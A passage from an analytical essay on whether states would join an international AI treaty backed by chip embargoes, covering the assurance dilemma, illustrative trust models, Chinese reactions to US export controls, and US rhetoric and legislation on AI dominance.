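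Pauly (2025), in *The Art of Coercion*, looks for the same problem in past efforts to stop South Africa, Iraq, Libya and Iran from acquiring nuclear weapons. He calls it the assurance dilemma, because what a state does to strengthen a threat tends to weaken its promise to withdraw the threat. He gives several reasons why a government may expect punishment even after it complies, and all of them could apply to an AI treaty.

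A target state can face several demands at once. In the 1970s and 1980s, South African leaders were under pressure over both their nuclear programme and apartheid. They concluded that giving way on nuclear weapons would bring no relief, because the sanctions over apartheid would continue. Similarly, China could be certified under Trager and colleagues' plan and still be refused chips because of another dispute with Washington.

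The target may also face several governments, any of which could continue the punishment alone. In the talks that led to the 2015 nuclear agreement, Iran had to consider what Israel and the US Congress might do, as well as what President Obama promised. The Obama administration kept the nuclear talks separate from disputes over Iran's missiles and foreign policy, and arranged legislation that limited Congress's role in lifting sanctions. These efforts helped produce an agreement, but President Trump withdrew from it in 2018. A state joining an AI treaty would similarly depend on several supplier countries and on future American administrations.

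Complying can also expose secrets that lead to further demands. After the Gulf War, Iraq destroyed its programmes for weapons of mass destruction and admitted inspectors, but tended to disclose only what it thought they already knew. During the 1990s, Iraqi leaders came to believe that no amount of compliance would end the sanctions. Saddam Hussein told his advisers that Iraq could "have sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors." A state that had built secret data centres would have a similar worry about declaring them under the MIRI draft.

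Libya shows how a state can ease this fear. American and British officials privately shared intelligence about the Libyan nuclear programme with Muammar Qaddafi's government, so it knew a confession would reveal little new. Qaddafi gave up the programme in 2003. Eight years later, American and British air power helped to overthrow him. The assurance was believable enough to produce an agreement, but it did not last, and other governments could conclude that similar assurances might not last either.

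Scholars disagree about how often assurances matter. In Kydd and McManus's model, in *Threats and Assurances in Crisis Bargaining*, threats are useful in most disputes, while assurances are necessary only when there would be a war without them. Pauly thinks that some assurance is always necessary, though it need not be perfect, because a government will take a larger risk of betrayal to escape a worse punishment. One of his own cases casts doubt on whether assurance is always necessary. In 2003, with American forces in Iraq, Iran scaled back its nuclear weapons work although nobody had tried to reassure it. But its concessions were partial, and some of the work continued in forms that were easier to hide or deny. This suggests that severe pressure could make a state comply grudgingly with an AI treaty even if it expected little in return, but might also encourage it to hide what it was doing.

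### A worked example

Some invented numbers show how these arguments fit together. They are illustrative, since nobody has measured such beliefs for any government.

Suppose a government outside the treaty thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the sponsors want enforcement and an 80 percent chance that they want containment, so the odds of enforcement are 1 to 4. After the sponsors act, the government updates these odds by multiplying them by the chance of that action if the sponsors want enforcement, divided by its chance if they want containment. Sponsors with either motive would ban chip sales to outsiders. If the ban is equally likely under both motives, the ratio is 1, so the odds stay at 1 to 4 and the government learns nothing about motives from the ban.

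Now suppose that the sponsors accept the same limits and inspections for their own AI companies. The government thinks there is a 90 percent chance they would do this if they want enforcement, but only a 15 percent chance if they want containment. The first chance is six times the second, so the odds that they want enforcement rise from 1 to 4 to 6 to 4, and the government's estimate rises from 20 to 60 percent.

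This result depends mostly on the low 15 percent chance that a hostile sponsor would accept the limits. Yoder (2026) explains in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* that a friendly gesture is convincing only if a state with hostile aims would be unlikely to make it. If the sponsors could easily cheat on the inspections, a hostile sponsor might accept the limits 60 percent of the time. The ratio would then be only 1.5, and the estimated chance of enforcement would rise to just 27 percent.

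Yoder also argues that states generally find it harder to prove good intentions than to prove that they will fight. A state that expects to become stronger may cooperate while others can still restrain it and stop later, which is an obvious worry about a sponsor that leads in AI. Honest states may also refuse to make a convincing gesture because it would leave them exposed, as American officials might if they thought China could cheat. And a state can be sincere about one issue but hostile on another. A real government could want both to prevent dangerous AI and to hold back China's army, although the example treats enforcement and containment as alternatives.

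To decide whether to join, the government must also estimate *q*, the chance that it would really get access to the chips. In the earlier notation, the gain from joining is now *d* − *c* + *qt* − *p*, where *p* is the humiliation or risk of yielding to a rival. Suppose that *p* is zero, access is worth 100, and the burden of the treaty's duties is 40 after subtracting the safety gained from the government's own restraint. Joining is then worthwhile if 100*q* is greater than 40, so *q* must be above 0.4. Suspicion can discourage a state both by lowering *q* and by raising *p*.

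The chance of access, *q*, depends on how likely honest and hostile sponsors each are to grant it, as well as on how likely the sponsors are to be honest. Suppose that honest sponsors would grant access 90 percent of the time and hostile ones 10 percent. If the government sees a 20 percent chance that the sponsors are honest, as it did originally, *q* is 0.26 and it stays out. If it sees a 60 percent chance, *q* is 0.58 and it joins. But *q* also reaches 0.58 at the original 20 percent if the treaty's rules make hostile sponsors grant access half of the time. A government can therefore join while remaining deeply suspicious of the sponsors, if it thinks they would find it hard to break their word.

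If the sponsors widen the embargo, regaining access becomes more valuable, perhaps 150 instead of 100, but the embargo may also look more like containment and reduce *q*.

| Embargo | Value of access | Believed chance of access (*q*) | Expected value | Does joining pay, at a cost of 40? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 100 | 0.50 | 50 | Yes |
| Wide, with a large loss of trust | 150 | 0.25 | 37.5 | No |
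| Wide, with a small loss of trust | 150 | 0.40 | 60 | Yes |

With access worth 150, a state gains by joining as long as *q* stays above about 0.27. Evidence from past sanctions and accessions is needed to judge whether real embargoes damage trust enough to push *q* below that level.

The example leaves out several things that could affect whether a state joins. A government frightened of advanced AI might gain more from the treaty than it gave up by complying, and would join without any promise of chips. Domestic politics could favor joining or refusing, since a leader may win support by defying a foreign embargo while companies at home demand an end to it. Joining could be humiliating if it looked like surrender, or prestigious if the state had helped to write the treaty. The value of access to foreign chips would also change as the country developed its own.

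### A model of joining an AI treaty

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, April 2025) models the choice between a treaty and the chance of winning an AI race. It studies agreements that would rely on special processors attached to AI chips. These processors could prove how someone had used a chip or block forbidden uses.

Two players, each a major power or a bloc, can either keep to the agreement or secretly break it. If both keep it, each gets 1. If either breaks it, they race, and the winner gets *w* while the loser gets 0. An uncontrolled race has a chance *r* of ending in a catastrophe, which leaves everyone with 0. If the first player to break the agreement has a chance *k* of winning a race that avoids catastrophe, it does better to keep the agreement as long as *w*(1 − *r*)*k* is less than 1. The situation is then a stag hunt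 like Jervis's, in which neither side gains by breaking the agreement if the other keeps it.

As an example, Aarne and Petrie set *w* at 1.5 and *r* at 0.1. They base *r* partly on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, in which the median respondent gave at least a 5 percent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. With these values, a player keeps to the agreement unless its chance of winning is above 74 percent.

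Aarne and Petrie treat the decision to enter the treaty as another round of the same game, except that one player starts ahead. They say that even a state with an 80 percent chance of winning might join, given plausible values. But it would not join with the values in their own example, where the treaty is worth 1, winning is worth 1.5, and the risk of catastrophe is 10 percent. Racing would then be worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8, or 1.08, to the leader. The leader would join if the risk of catastrophe were above about 17 percent, if winning were worth less than about 1.39, or if the trailing state offered concessions that made the treaty worth more than 1.08 to the leader.

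In this model, a trailing state with a 20 percent chance of winning the race would readily join the treaty, because racing is worth only 0.27 to it. The leader is the reluctant party, and the state that an embargo would most likely target needs no pressure to join.

That result depends on both players being certain that the treaty will give them what it promises. The model contains no trade restrictions and no doubts about motives. If the trailing state instead sees only a 25 percent chance that the leader will honour the agreement, and expects to end up with nothing otherwise, joining is worth 0.25 and it stays out. An embargo that halved its chance of winning would reduce the value of the race to 0.135 and lead it to join, unless the embargo also reduced its trust in the leader to below 13.5 percent. The worked example has the same trade-off, but here only severe distrust keeps the state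 out.

The payoffs are also crude. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that most states would rather be dominated by another country than destroyed by AI, and that allowing for this could make racing more tempting. The model also has only two players, so it leaves out non-aligned states that have no hope of winning the race. Such a state could free-ride on an agreement between the great powers, so its decision about joining would depend much more on how burdensome the treaty's duties were and whether it expected to receive the chips.

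## How does China interpret US controls on AI chips?

Chinese officials described American chip controls as an attempt to hold back China's development even before the main controls took effect. The accusation could also be a bargaining move, so their statements need to be checked against what China has done.

### What Washington said the controls were for

In October 2022 the United States began requiring licences to sell China the most powerful AI chips, computers that contain them and many tools for making advanced chips. Officials would review most licence applications with a presumption of denial.

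The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security introduced the licences in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), giving military and human rights reasons. It wrote that China was using advanced computing to speed up military decisions, improve autonomous military systems and design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles. It added that China was using AI surveillance tools to track its citizens "without regard for basic human rights".

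The bureau said it applied the controls to all of China, not just its armed forces, because sellers could not reliably tell military and civilian buyers apart. Under a policy called military-civil fusion, the Chinese government spends heavily on removing barriers between civilian research, business and the defence industry. Earlier limits on Americans' support for foreign weapons programmes generally applied only if the Americans knew what their work was for, and the policy made that harder to know. The bureau had already blacklisted 28 Chinese organisations involved in advanced computing, four of them over supercomputers it believed were used for nuclear weapons work. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, makes the same argument in *Foreign Affairs*, writing that China has "no meaningful separation between the military and civilian realms".

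Some details of the rule fit this security purpose. US officials could judge applications for chipmaking tools case by case when the factory in China belonged to a company from the United States or certain friendly countries. A temporary licence let some manufacturing in China continue if the products were for use elsewhere. A government that only wanted to damage Chinese industry would have had little reason to include either measure, although both also protected foreign companies.

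Other details are easier to read as containment. The bureau wrote that China's ability to make such chips itself would be against American interests, which goes further than refusing to sell them. In its statement of reasons, the bureau also named nothing that China could do to have the controls lifted.

Sullivan had described the aim more bluntly three weeks earlier, on 16 September. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022), he said the United States used to think it enough to stay a couple of generations ahead in key technologies, but now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced logic and memory chips. He added that controls on Russia had shown such measures could also "impose costs on adversaries".

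A policy of keeping the largest possible lead is close to containment, at least in chips, because China could not bring it to an end by changing any particular behaviour. But Sullivan was talking about a small group of technologies, and he justified the lead on security grounds. He later told the podcast The Cognitive Revolution that the administration's approach had been to "compete like hell" while using intensive diplomacy to keep the competition from becoming a conflict.

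The US and Chinese governments both say that the United States wants to stay well ahead of China in advanced chips, but they disagree about whether it wants that lead for protection or for dominance.

### Four years of Chinese replies

On 13 September 2022, three days before Sullivan's speech, Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning commented on the new controls, which had so far only been reported in the press. Asia News Network's *US' planned curbs on chip exports seen as tech hegemony* (2022) reports that she said the United States hoped to keep China and all other developing countries forever at the lower end of the industrial chain.

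The day after the controls began, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning repeated the charge, accusing Washington of abusing export controls "to maintain its sci-tech hegemony" (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on October 8, 2022*, 2022). She did not mention the military reasons the Americans had given. Two days later, the state newspaper China Daily (2022) reported commentators' view that the controls were part of a systematic push to contain China's rise in technology. In November, Lamb (2022) discussed Sullivan's speech in an opinion piece for the state broadcaster CGTN that accused Washington of a Cold War mentality.

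In March 2023, President Xi Jinping told members of a political advisory body in Beijing that Western countries led by the United States had carried out "all-round containment, encirclement and suppression of China", according to the Hong Kong broadcaster RTHK (2023). The quoted remarks concern Western policy in general and do not mention chips. Michigan Public (2023) called the accusation a rare explicit criticism of the United States by Xi.

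In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which capped chip exports to most countries and kept the existing block on China. Global Times' *AI is humanity's common asset* (2025) reports that foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun accused Washington of abusing export controls "to maliciously suppress China". He said the real purpose was to deprive developing countries, including China, of the right to make their own scientific progress.

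The Trump administration began withdrawing that rule in May 2025, but warned companies that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips anywhere in the world could break American export controls. China's commerce ministry replied that the United States was "abusing export controls to suppress and contain China", according to The Star's *China slams US 'bullying' over new chip warnings*. The ministry also warned that anyone who helped enforce the American measures could be breaking Chinese law.

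The May warning gave Beijing a stronger case than the 2022 controls had, because the United States was now discouraging other countries from using a Chinese company's chips as well as refusing to sell China its own. In Global Times' *US claim of using Huawei AI chips 'anywhere' breaks its export controls* (2025), the trade researcher Li Yong called this "hegemonic thinking" that restricted other countries' choice of technology. The United States would defend the policy as a way to keep AI technology from adversaries, but that does not easily explain why a company in a third country should avoid a Chinese chip.

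On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in data centres abroad. Guo called the measure "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction"; the latter means using American law to control business in other countries. Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) also reports that he accused the United States of unjustifiably suppressing China's high-tech industries. Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, but also called for consultation.

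In their November replies, both ministries complained that the United States had departed from understandings between the two countries, without specifying which ones. Neither report of the replies contains the word "containment". President Trump was on his way to meet Xi in Shenzhen when the rule came out, so the ministries may have avoided the harsher word for the sake of the summit. The complaint about broken understandings may matter more for a treaty, because it concerns whether the United States keeps its promises.

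### Do Chinese officials believe the accusation?

Chinese officials would probably have used much of this language whatever they believed. At the October 2022 press conference, Mao also said that attempts to use Xinjiang "to suppress and contain China" would fail, in answer to a question about a vote in the UN Human Rights Council. China regularly complains that the chip controls overstretch the concept of national security. Its foreign ministry made the same complaint in October 2026, after the United States banned its government agencies from using the Chinese AI model DeepSeek, a measure that withheld no technology from China.

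American officials can therefore reasonably argue that Beijing would object to any limit. They can also point out that the November 2026 rule exempted systems used by online retailers and social media companies. The Commerce Department said these systems did not pose the same security threat, according to The Korea Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026). The department said the rule was meant to stop Chinese users from getting round existing controls. Billions of dollars' worth of restricted Nvidia chips had already gone to data centres that Chinese AI companies used.

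But a government that objects to everything may still believe what it says about chips. American officials who took its routine objections as proof of bad faith would repeat the mistake that Jervis found in Acheson's remarks about NATO.

Xi's 2023 remark is somewhat better evidence of what he believes, since Chinese leaders rarely named the United States so directly. But he also had a domestic reason to blame foreigners. *China's Response to American-led "Containment and Suppression"* (Hass, 2023) describes an economy with weak consumer demand, falling foreign investment and record youth unemployment.

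Hass offers some evidence of what people in Beijing were thinking in private, drawn from unofficial talks with Chinese scholars between January and July 2023. A senior scholar whom policymakers regularly consulted said people in Beijing felt that China faced hostile American-led efforts to damage its image and suppress its rise. Scholars in such talks may expect foreigners to pass on what they hear, so their statements may also be a form of bargaining. But this account fits the strategy that Hass observed. China seemed to want less pressure in the short term while it became less vulnerable to future restrictions, and he saw no sign that it hoped for better relations with Washington.

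China's policy of technological self-reliance is better evidence of how it interprets the controls than any statement, because the policy costs money, but it began well before the 2022 controls. *China's AI development model in an era of technological deglobalization*, a study by the German research institute MERICS, notes that the Communist Party has long treated science as a matter of national security. A national project to link computing centres started in 2021. MERICS nonetheless concludes that American policy turned self-reliance from a goal into a necessity. Part of the computing network combines different kinds of chips so that AI developers can do more with the ones they have.

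Chinese policymakers were also preparing for restrictions that the United States had not imposed. They worried that export controls might spread to open-source AI software, which anyone can normally download and modify, and they increased support for Chinese alternatives, including programming tools from Baidu and Huawei. MERICS thought controls on open-source software unlikely, but the preparations suggest that policymakers expected the United States to cut China off further.

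Wanting to stop depending on American chips does not show why Chinese officials think the US imposed the controls, because a government that fully accepted that the controls had a military purpose would have just as much reason to want this. Some outside the Chinese government also see the controls as hostile to China's AI industry. MERICS, for example, wrote that the Biden administration aimed to undermine China's AI ambitions.

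Chinese officials have distinguished between American restrictions and international rules for AI. In the January 2025 statement, Guo accused Washington of suppression but also called China an active advocate of global AI governance, citing China's own initiative and a UN resolution. This was partly a bid for developing countries' support. The resolution was also about help with building AI capacity, which is much easier to support than a limit on that capacity. Public comments on the chip controls by Chinese AI safety researchers are hard to find. These researchers might be more willing than trade officials to see a safety purpose in a chip embargo, but there is little evidence of this.

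### How Washington read China's mineral controls

China also restricts exports of minerals whose supply it dominates, and American reactions to those controls can be compared with Chinese reactions to US chip controls. China's controls cover rare earths, a group of metals used in powerful magnets and electronics, as well as gallium and germanium, which chipmakers use.

| Date | New restrictions | Relief |
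|---|---|---|
| 2024 | China generally bans exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States, and bans exports of dual-use goods to the US military | |
| April 2025 | China introduces controls on certain rare earths | |
| 9 October 2025 | China extends its rare-earth controls to some goods made abroad | |
| November 2025 | | China suspends the October controls and the general mineral ban for a year |
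| 22 June 2026 | China imposes export controls on ten American companies | |
| 9 November 2026 | | China extends the suspension of the October controls by two months |
| 24 November 2026 | | China extends the suspension of the general mineral ban to 27 January 2027 |

China's October 2025 export controls closely resembled the American ones, including the kind of long-arm jurisdiction that Beijing condemned. *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025) required a foreign company to get a Chinese permit before exporting certain magnets and other materials from one foreign country to another, if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 percent of their value. It was the first time China had applied its export controls to trade between other countries, according to White & Case's *China imposes extraterritorial jurisdiction and a 50% Rule for export controls*.

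The ministry also gave similar reasons, saying the controls would protect national security. It said it would generally refuse permits for military users or for weapons of mass destruction, and would review applications connected with advanced chips, or with AI that had potential military uses, case by case. Case-by-case review was milder than the American presumption of denial, but it still let the ministry refuse.

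The security explanation did little to reassure critics in Washington. Even after China agreed to suspend the October controls, *China Pauses Some Rare Earth Export Curbs While Retaining Levers of Control* (2025), from the Washington think tank Foundation for Defense of Democracies, called China's measures "hostile trade actions" and warned that Beijing was keeping its "most potent weapons". Sullivan's *Foreign Affairs* essay similarly attributes China's industrial dominance, including roughly three-quarters of the world's battery cell manufacturing, to a deliberate strategy.

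This suggests that governments facing a chokepoint tend to suspect the worst, as the security dilemma would predict. But the evidence covers only two rival states, and the American views come from a think tank and a former official, not the US government. The Americans also had good reason for suspicion, because China sometimes openly described its controls as retaliation. CNA's *China imposes export controls on 10 US companies* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called the June 2026 measures a response to an "egregious act", the addition of Chinese companies to a US list of military enterprises. The targets included the rare-earth producer MP Materials, though Kok's *China moves against US rare earth, defence firms in 'calibrated' response* (2026) presents the move as limited.

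China's restraint in November 2026 is harder to reconcile with its rhetoric. A week after threatening countermeasures over the new chip rule, the commerce ministry extended the suspension of its ban on mineral exports. In Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026), the trade researcher Zhou Mi called this a sign of "continued goodwill and flexibility". The News International's *China makes fresh move on critical minerals in US trade war* (2026) described the extension as an effort to avoid escalation after the summit between Trump and Xi.

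The decision shows that China will sometimes accept a new American restriction to protect a wider deal, but not that it had stopped suspecting containment. The new suspension lasted two months, compared with a year for the previous one, so China could soon use the threat again. The ban on exports to the US military also stayed in force.

### What a treaty would inherit

A treaty restricting the same chips would face suspicion from the start. In the October 2022 rule, the bureau promised to replace its unilateral chip controls with multilateral ones if a relevant export control group adopted them. It probably meant a supplier club, an informal group of exporting states that coordinate whom they will not supply, rather than a treaty. Still, Beijing could easily present a treaty covering the same chips as the next stage of the same policy.

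Some of China's objections would apply less to a treaty. The charge of long-arm jurisdiction would be weaker if the countries enforcing the embargo had agreed to it. In January 2025, China complained that the US was splitting the world into tiers, and it could make the same complaint about a division between parties and non-parties. But a non-party could change its tier by joining the treaty, provided that joining restored its access to chips.

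China's recent experience gives it reasons to doubt that compliance would bring relief from export controls. In the November 2025 truce, Washington promised to suspend a new rule that would have extended its controls to subsidiaries of blacklisted Chinese companies, and China then suspended its own October measures. This partial relief followed Chinese pressure over minerals, with no reported change in how China used AI for military purposes. Chinese officials could reasonably conclude that retaliation works better than compliance. If so, they might first respond to a treaty embargo by restricting minerals again and bargaining for an exemption.

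The new chip rule a year later would make an American assurance harder to believe. It came during a truce, three days before a summit, and Chinese officials said it broke existing understandings. They might accept that a treaty was sincerely meant for safety but still expect Washington to find another reason to withhold chips after China joined. They would then think access (*q*) less likely, even if the treaty itself looked no more like containment.

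## Does US talk of AI dominance make a neutral treaty implausible?

In January 2025, three days after returning to office, President Trump signed *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an executive order that made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". The order also required officials to review agencies' actions under President Biden's 2023 order on safe and trustworthy AI, and to suspend, revise or rescind any that conflicted with the new policy.

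A government deciding whether to join an American-backed treaty would have to reconcile America's stated aim of AI dominance with a promise that the treaty's trade restrictions were only about safety.

### What American officials have said

Trump went further in July 2025. In a quotation at the front of the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), he called it a national security imperative to achieve "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". On its *AI Action Plan* web page, the administration says that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem "will set the global standards".

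American officials have also rejected the kind of international body that all three treaty proposals rely on. At a UN Security Council debate in September 2025, the White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios said, "We totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control", according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. Also in 2025, the United States told the UN's disarmament committee that efforts to control AI through global bodies were "counterproductive" and that AI governance had to respect national sovereignty. Kratsios repeated the rejection in New Delhi in February 2026, according to AFP's *U.S. 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026).

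In US policy, AI dominance partly means selling American technology abroad. The Washington think tank CSIS explains in *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* that a July 2025 US order on AI exports aims to have other countries adopt American technology, standards and governance models. A country that wants customers everywhere has some reason to avoid a wide embargo. But if only parties to the treaty could buy AI chips, and most of those chips were American, outsiders might suspect that the treaty was a way to recruit customers.

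Trump became blunter in September 2026, when the heads of several American AI companies were calling for slower development. Al Jazeera's *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026) reports that he would rather not "integrate" with China on AI: "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." He also said that people who wanted to slow AI were trying to "stop our progress, because we're leading China by a lot". Trump suspected that safety limits were a cover for holding his country back, and Chinese officials might suspect the same of a chip embargo.

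Three days later, after meeting AI executives at the White House, Trump again rejected both a slowdown and cooperation with China on safety (Gillund 2026, *Trump avviser KI-samarbeid*).

In November Trump took the message to a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. Reports differ on one word of what he said. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026) quotes him as opposing "any form of robust regulation", and IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026) gives the same wording from White House press pool reports. But Hürriyet Daily News' *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'* (2026) has "globalist regulation", which would leave room for strict American rules. He would not welcome a binding treaty under either version.

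AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, paraphrases Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying the next day that American AI labs had to keep their technological lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models used in cyberattacks. On this view, the lead is itself a safety measure, so an American official could sincerely defend a chip embargo as a way to keep people safe and also value it for keeping China behind.

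### How much should the talk change anyone's mind?

A state that says it seeks dominance gives other states a reason to see its safety measures as a way to achieve it. The strength of that reason depends on who else would talk the same way.

The government in the earlier worked example sees a 20 percent chance that the treaty's sponsors want enforcement rather than containment. Suppose that nearly all American politicians promise dominance because voters like it, so that 80 percent of sincere sponsors would make that promise, compared with 95 percent of hostile ones. Hearing the promise lowers the government's estimate only to 17 percent. If just 30 percent of sincere sponsors would make it, the estimate falls to 7 percent.

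There is some reason to take boasts of dominance more seriously than friendly words. A government that planned to use a treaty for containment would want to hide the plan, so it would talk about safety and fairness, as an honest government would. Announcing that it wants to stay dominant gains it nothing abroad, but may gain it support at home. *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech executives* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Trump made his promise never to "stifle the growth" of AI at the launch of a chatbot for Americans using government services. But *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) attributes his resistance mainly to the contest with China, which suggests that he would say much the same without an audience. Domestic politics is also a weaker explanation for the remarks at the Security Council and in Shenzhen, which American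 officials addressed to foreign governments.

The United States has acted somewhat more cooperatively than the speeches suggest. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) contrasts the two governments' first AI dialogue with Trump's public dismissals. The day before Trump said he would rather not integrate, the White House announced a channel with Beijing to discuss AI incidents. In November, according to Bessent, the two presidents agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. These steps are useful, but the United States gives up little by taking them, because none of them limits how powerful an AI system American companies may build.

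US talk of dominance may add little to China's distrust, because Chinese officials were already accusing Washington of holding China back before Sullivan's 2022 remark about a large lead. At the September 2025 Security Council debate, China's executive vice foreign minister objected to "artificially imposed technological barriers" and to cutting supply chains, according to the United Nations transcript. Both complaints are about US actions. In the same speech he backed a central role for the UN in governing AI and said AI must remain under human control. If Beijing is judging mainly by the chip controls, softer US rhetoric would not reassure it much.

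### A treaty between hostile governments

Rivals have signed serious arms agreements after years of hostile talk. In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire". In December 1987 he and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned both countries' ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres.

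Reagan had offered much the same bargain in 1981, but Moscow refused it as one-sided because the Soviet missiles were already in place and the American ones were not. By 1987 the Americans had missiles in Europe to give up. Under the INF Treaty, signed that year, they destroyed 846 missiles and the Soviets destroyed 1,846. Each side could inspect the other's declared sites at short notice and stationed inspectors outside one of the other's missile plants, at Votkinsk in Russia and Magna in Utah. Soviet officials could therefore check that the Americans were destroying their missiles, even if they still took Reagan's "evil empire" speech at face value.

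Gorbachev also signed without settling his larger worry about American intentions. He feared Reagan's planned defence against nuclear missiles, and a summit in October 1986 had broken down over it. Early in 1987 he agreed to treat the missiles in Europe separately. He could then sign even if he believed the United States was still seeking an advantage, as long as he expected it to carry out this particular bargain.

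The INF case shows that harsh words need not rule out a later agreement, but it is weaker evidence about a president who is still promising dominance while his diplomats negotiate. By the signing, Reagan's speech was more than four years old, he and Gorbachev had already met twice, and Gorbachev wanted to spend less on arms. The INF Treaty also had only two original parties, with comparable arsenals, and put no trade restrictions on anyone else, whereas a state outside an AI treaty would be asked to accept a restriction designed by others.

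Still, current American policy on AI differs from the approach the United States took in 1987, when it gave up missiles of its own. In November 2026 it tightened limits on Chinese companies' access to chips, and three days later Trump told foreign leaders that he opposed anything that would "stifle" AI. A state subject to such limits could fairly conclude that the United States accepts restrictions on AI as long as they fall on other countries.

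### Does the United States limit its own companies?

The main US federal restraint on frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, is a voluntary accord that Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies promised to set up "robust internal controls", hire an outside auditor to check them, and have a committee of each company's board review the results. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Its text leaves open the possibility of turning these steps into law later.

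The accord would do little to reassure a foreign government. It does not limit AI capabilities, imposes no legal penalty on companies that break their commitments, and gives foreign inspectors no role in the audits.

Members of Congress have proposed much more. By 4 December 2026 they had put forward three major plans to regulate frontier AI, none of which had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), from the AI policy publication Transformer, compares them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of AI models and let the government block dangerous ones, but they differ in how far they would restrain developers.

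| Proposal | Main features |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Government approval before a company releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (a discussion draft with one Republican backer) | Government evaluators inside AI companies; developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties; power to limit how fast capabilities grow |

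The SAFE AI Act would matter most to a suspicious foreign government because it would let the US government limit the growth of AI capabilities, which would hold back the American lead. Requiring approval before release protects the public from dangerous products, but a company could still build a very powerful model and use it in-house, which would also worry a rival state. However, the Act would allow a limit on capabilities without requiring one, and most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start.

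The choice of regulator might also make Chinese officials suspicious, because the Commerce Department already runs the export controls on chips. That would be a poor reason for China to dismiss a real limit on American companies. But Chinese officials would probably want to see the department use its new powers against an American developer before they believed it was neutral.

Some developers want limits as well. On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on how far their systems may exceed human ability, and raise the limit only after showing that they have adequate safeguards (*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, The Next Web, November 2026). They suggested measuring ability by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text.

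Jared Kaplan of the rival developer Anthropic replied on 4 December 2026 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. Gaming is a bigger problem between rival states than between companies, because a foreign government would have to trust scores from firms it suspects of serving American power.

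These proposals show that concern about safety in the United States goes well beyond officials who want to hold China back, but none of the proposals is binding yet. Companies can drop a voluntary limit when a competitor pulls ahead, and limits that companies revise themselves could rise as fast as their models improve.

### Why a law would count for more than new wording

Limits on AI at home would be more convincing evidence that the United States is not seeking containment than an end to talk of dominance. A government bent on containment would have good reason to drop such talk and could do so easily, but limits at home would require it to give up something it wants. If American companies are ahead, they would reach a ceiling on capabilities first, which could let Chinese companies catch up, whereas an embargo without a ceiling would protect the American lead.

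The table below uses the earlier example to compare the two signals. The chances are again invented, and each row starts from a 20 percent belief that the sponsors want enforcement.

| What the sponsors do | Chance if they want enforcement | Chance if they want containment | New belief in enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop talking about dominance | 90% | 70% | 24% |
| Pass binding limits that voters demanded | 90% | 50% | 31% |
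| Accept binding limits and inspections with little pressure from voters | 90% | 15% | 60% |

The middle row poses a difficulty. If American voters forced limits on a reluctant government, the limits would be evidence that Americans feared AI, but weaker evidence of what that government wanted to do to China. A law could also restrain companies but exempt military and intelligence projects. Foreign governments would look closely at such an exemption because military power is a large part of what they fear.

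A law would at least last longer than a speech or an executive order. Biden's order on AI safety survived less than fifteen months before Trump revoked it, and a future president could discard Trump's policy of dominance just as quickly. Repealing a law takes an act of Congress. But a law is also difficult to pass, because Trump would have to sign a limit of the kind he has promised never to impose, or two-thirds of both houses would have to override his veto. If he did sign, the step would be more persuasive abroad because he had publicly refused to accept such a limit.

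Even a strict American law would not require anyone to sell chips to China after it joined. Domestic limits raise *q*, the believed chance of access, only indirectly, by making the sponsors seem more likely to be honest. China could therefore still want the promise of access written into the treaty.

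## How do non-aligned states see AI trade restrictions?

In January 2025, just before leaving office, the Biden administration tried to ration AI chips worldwide. Its AI Diffusion Rule sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close partners, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan, could buy chips almost freely. China, Russia and other countries under an American arms embargo could buy hardly any. Each remaining country, in the middle tier, could import about 50,000 advanced chips by the end of 2027.

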